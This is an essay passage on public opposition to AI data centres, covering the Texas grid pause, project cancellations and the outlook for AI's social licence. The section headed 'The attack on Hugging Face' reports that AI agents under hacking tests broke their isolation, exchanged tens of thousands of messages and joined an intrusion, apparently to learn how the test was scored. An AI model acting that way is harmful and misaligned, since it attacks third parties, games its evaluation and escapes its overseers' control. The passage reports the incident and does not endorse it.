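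Texas went further than any town when its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators on August 3 to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of water and power. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) explains that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of those requests came from data centres. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, postponed its first group study of these requests and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

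The pause may not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to data centres that rely entirely on their own power plants, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The day after the order, lawyers in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting up without ERCOT.

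In September, Abbott also suspended environmental permits for data centres, but the state began issuing them again in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10. Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

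### The attack on Hugging Face

A frightening accident could turn complaints about AI's use of water and electricity into a wider rejection of AI, as Chernobyl turned Italy against nuclear power. The closest thing to such an accident so far happened in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

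Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios) reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack probably didn't cause it. OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord were voluntary.

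The attack had no obvious effect on the polls either. In Heatmap's surveys, strong opposition to data centres rose by 17 percentage points between February and May, before the attack, but by 7 points between May and August. This is a poor test, because people can be alarmed by rogue AI agents without changing their minds about a local data centre. A better test would compare answers to the same question about AI safety before and after July. Still, the attack harmed a company few people outside the industry had heard of, and nobody had to leave their home. An AI accident that killed people could change opinion much more.

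### Does dislike lead to decline?

So far, people's dislike of AI hasn't stopped them from using it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. People can vote against a local data centre and still use a chatbot at work, because the chatbot can run in a data centre hundreds of miles away.

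Public opposition has led to the cancellation of data center projects. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Smolaks, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company Relae counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap put that quarter's cancellations at about $130 billion (Random Lengths News, 2026, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*). The two firms presumably include different projects, so the true scale is uncertain.

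It is much harder to find a case in which opposition clearly reduced total computing capacity. These counts cover the projects developers cancelled, not what they built instead. Some of the projects might not have gone ahead even without opposition. The head of the Texan regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 46 cancelled, stalled or withdrawn projects, but it analysed the surrounding communities and their concerns. Nobody seems to have checked, for a large group of cancelled projects, whether the same companies built elsewhere, in the United States or abroad.

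Spending figures suggest that most of the money has stayed in the industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, estimated in May that blocked projects were worth 8–20% of a year's capital spending. That same month, the rating agency Moody's raised its spending forecast for six large cloud companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. It considered chip shortages a more pressing constraint than local opposition. Opposition doesn't always stop a project. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began a few weeks after residents voted against it.

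A simple calculation shows when refusals would start to matter. If councils and protesters stop a share $p$ of proposals, a developer needs on average

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

proposals for each data centre it builds. Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled, so a developer needs about two contested proposals per success. That is a nuisance, but most cancellations come early, before the developer has spent much. If opponents stopped 90% of proposals, it would need ten, and suitable sites might become scarcer than chips.

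Even a complete ban on new data centres would not freeze AI where it is. Epoch AI's forecast that computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year while electricity use grows 1.6-fold implies that each unit of power does about 1.44 times as much computing every year. If that continued and owners kept replacing their old chips, existing buildings with a fixed supply of power could do about 38 times as much computing after ten years:

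$$\left(\frac{2.3}{1.6}\right)^{10} \approx 38.$$

This would be far slower than the present rate, but it would not be stagnation. Companies would also build in countries that welcomed them, so a national ban would give other countries a larger share of the world's computing capacity. It would reduce the total only to the extent that those countries lacked power, chips or permission to import chips.

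### Which loss could last for decades?

AI is more likely at present to lose its social licence than its credibility, because voters and officials are already withdrawing their acceptance of data centres. Its credibility has suffered no comparable loss. Scientists can check many of AI's results and customers can judge its products, whereas the officials who funded AI in the 1970s depended heavily on what experts told them. A crash could scare investors away for a few years, but confidence would probably stay low for decades only if AI also stopped improving.

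Public opposition could last longer. Most of the new restrictions last from six months to a few years, but a county in Arkansas has adopted a moratorium through 2031, although it had received no proposals. Voters in one Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). American resistance to nuclear power also began with local protests, and it lasted for decades.

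The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, because companies can pay to fix many of the problems people complain about with data centres. Meta has agreed to buy so much electricity in Louisiana that the power company expects to save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Developers can also recycle water or build their own power plants, though gas turbines have brought new protests about air pollution. No payment would satisfy people who think AI itself is too dangerous. If opposition remained just as strong where developers covered all the costs, it would probably have become opposition to AI, which politicians would find much harder to settle.

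Texas may provide an early test of whether a pause could become permanent. Abbott's audit mainly covers costs and resources, which developers can negotiate over. If Hinojosa keeps the grid closed after developers accept the state's terms, companies will have more reason to fear a permanent pause.
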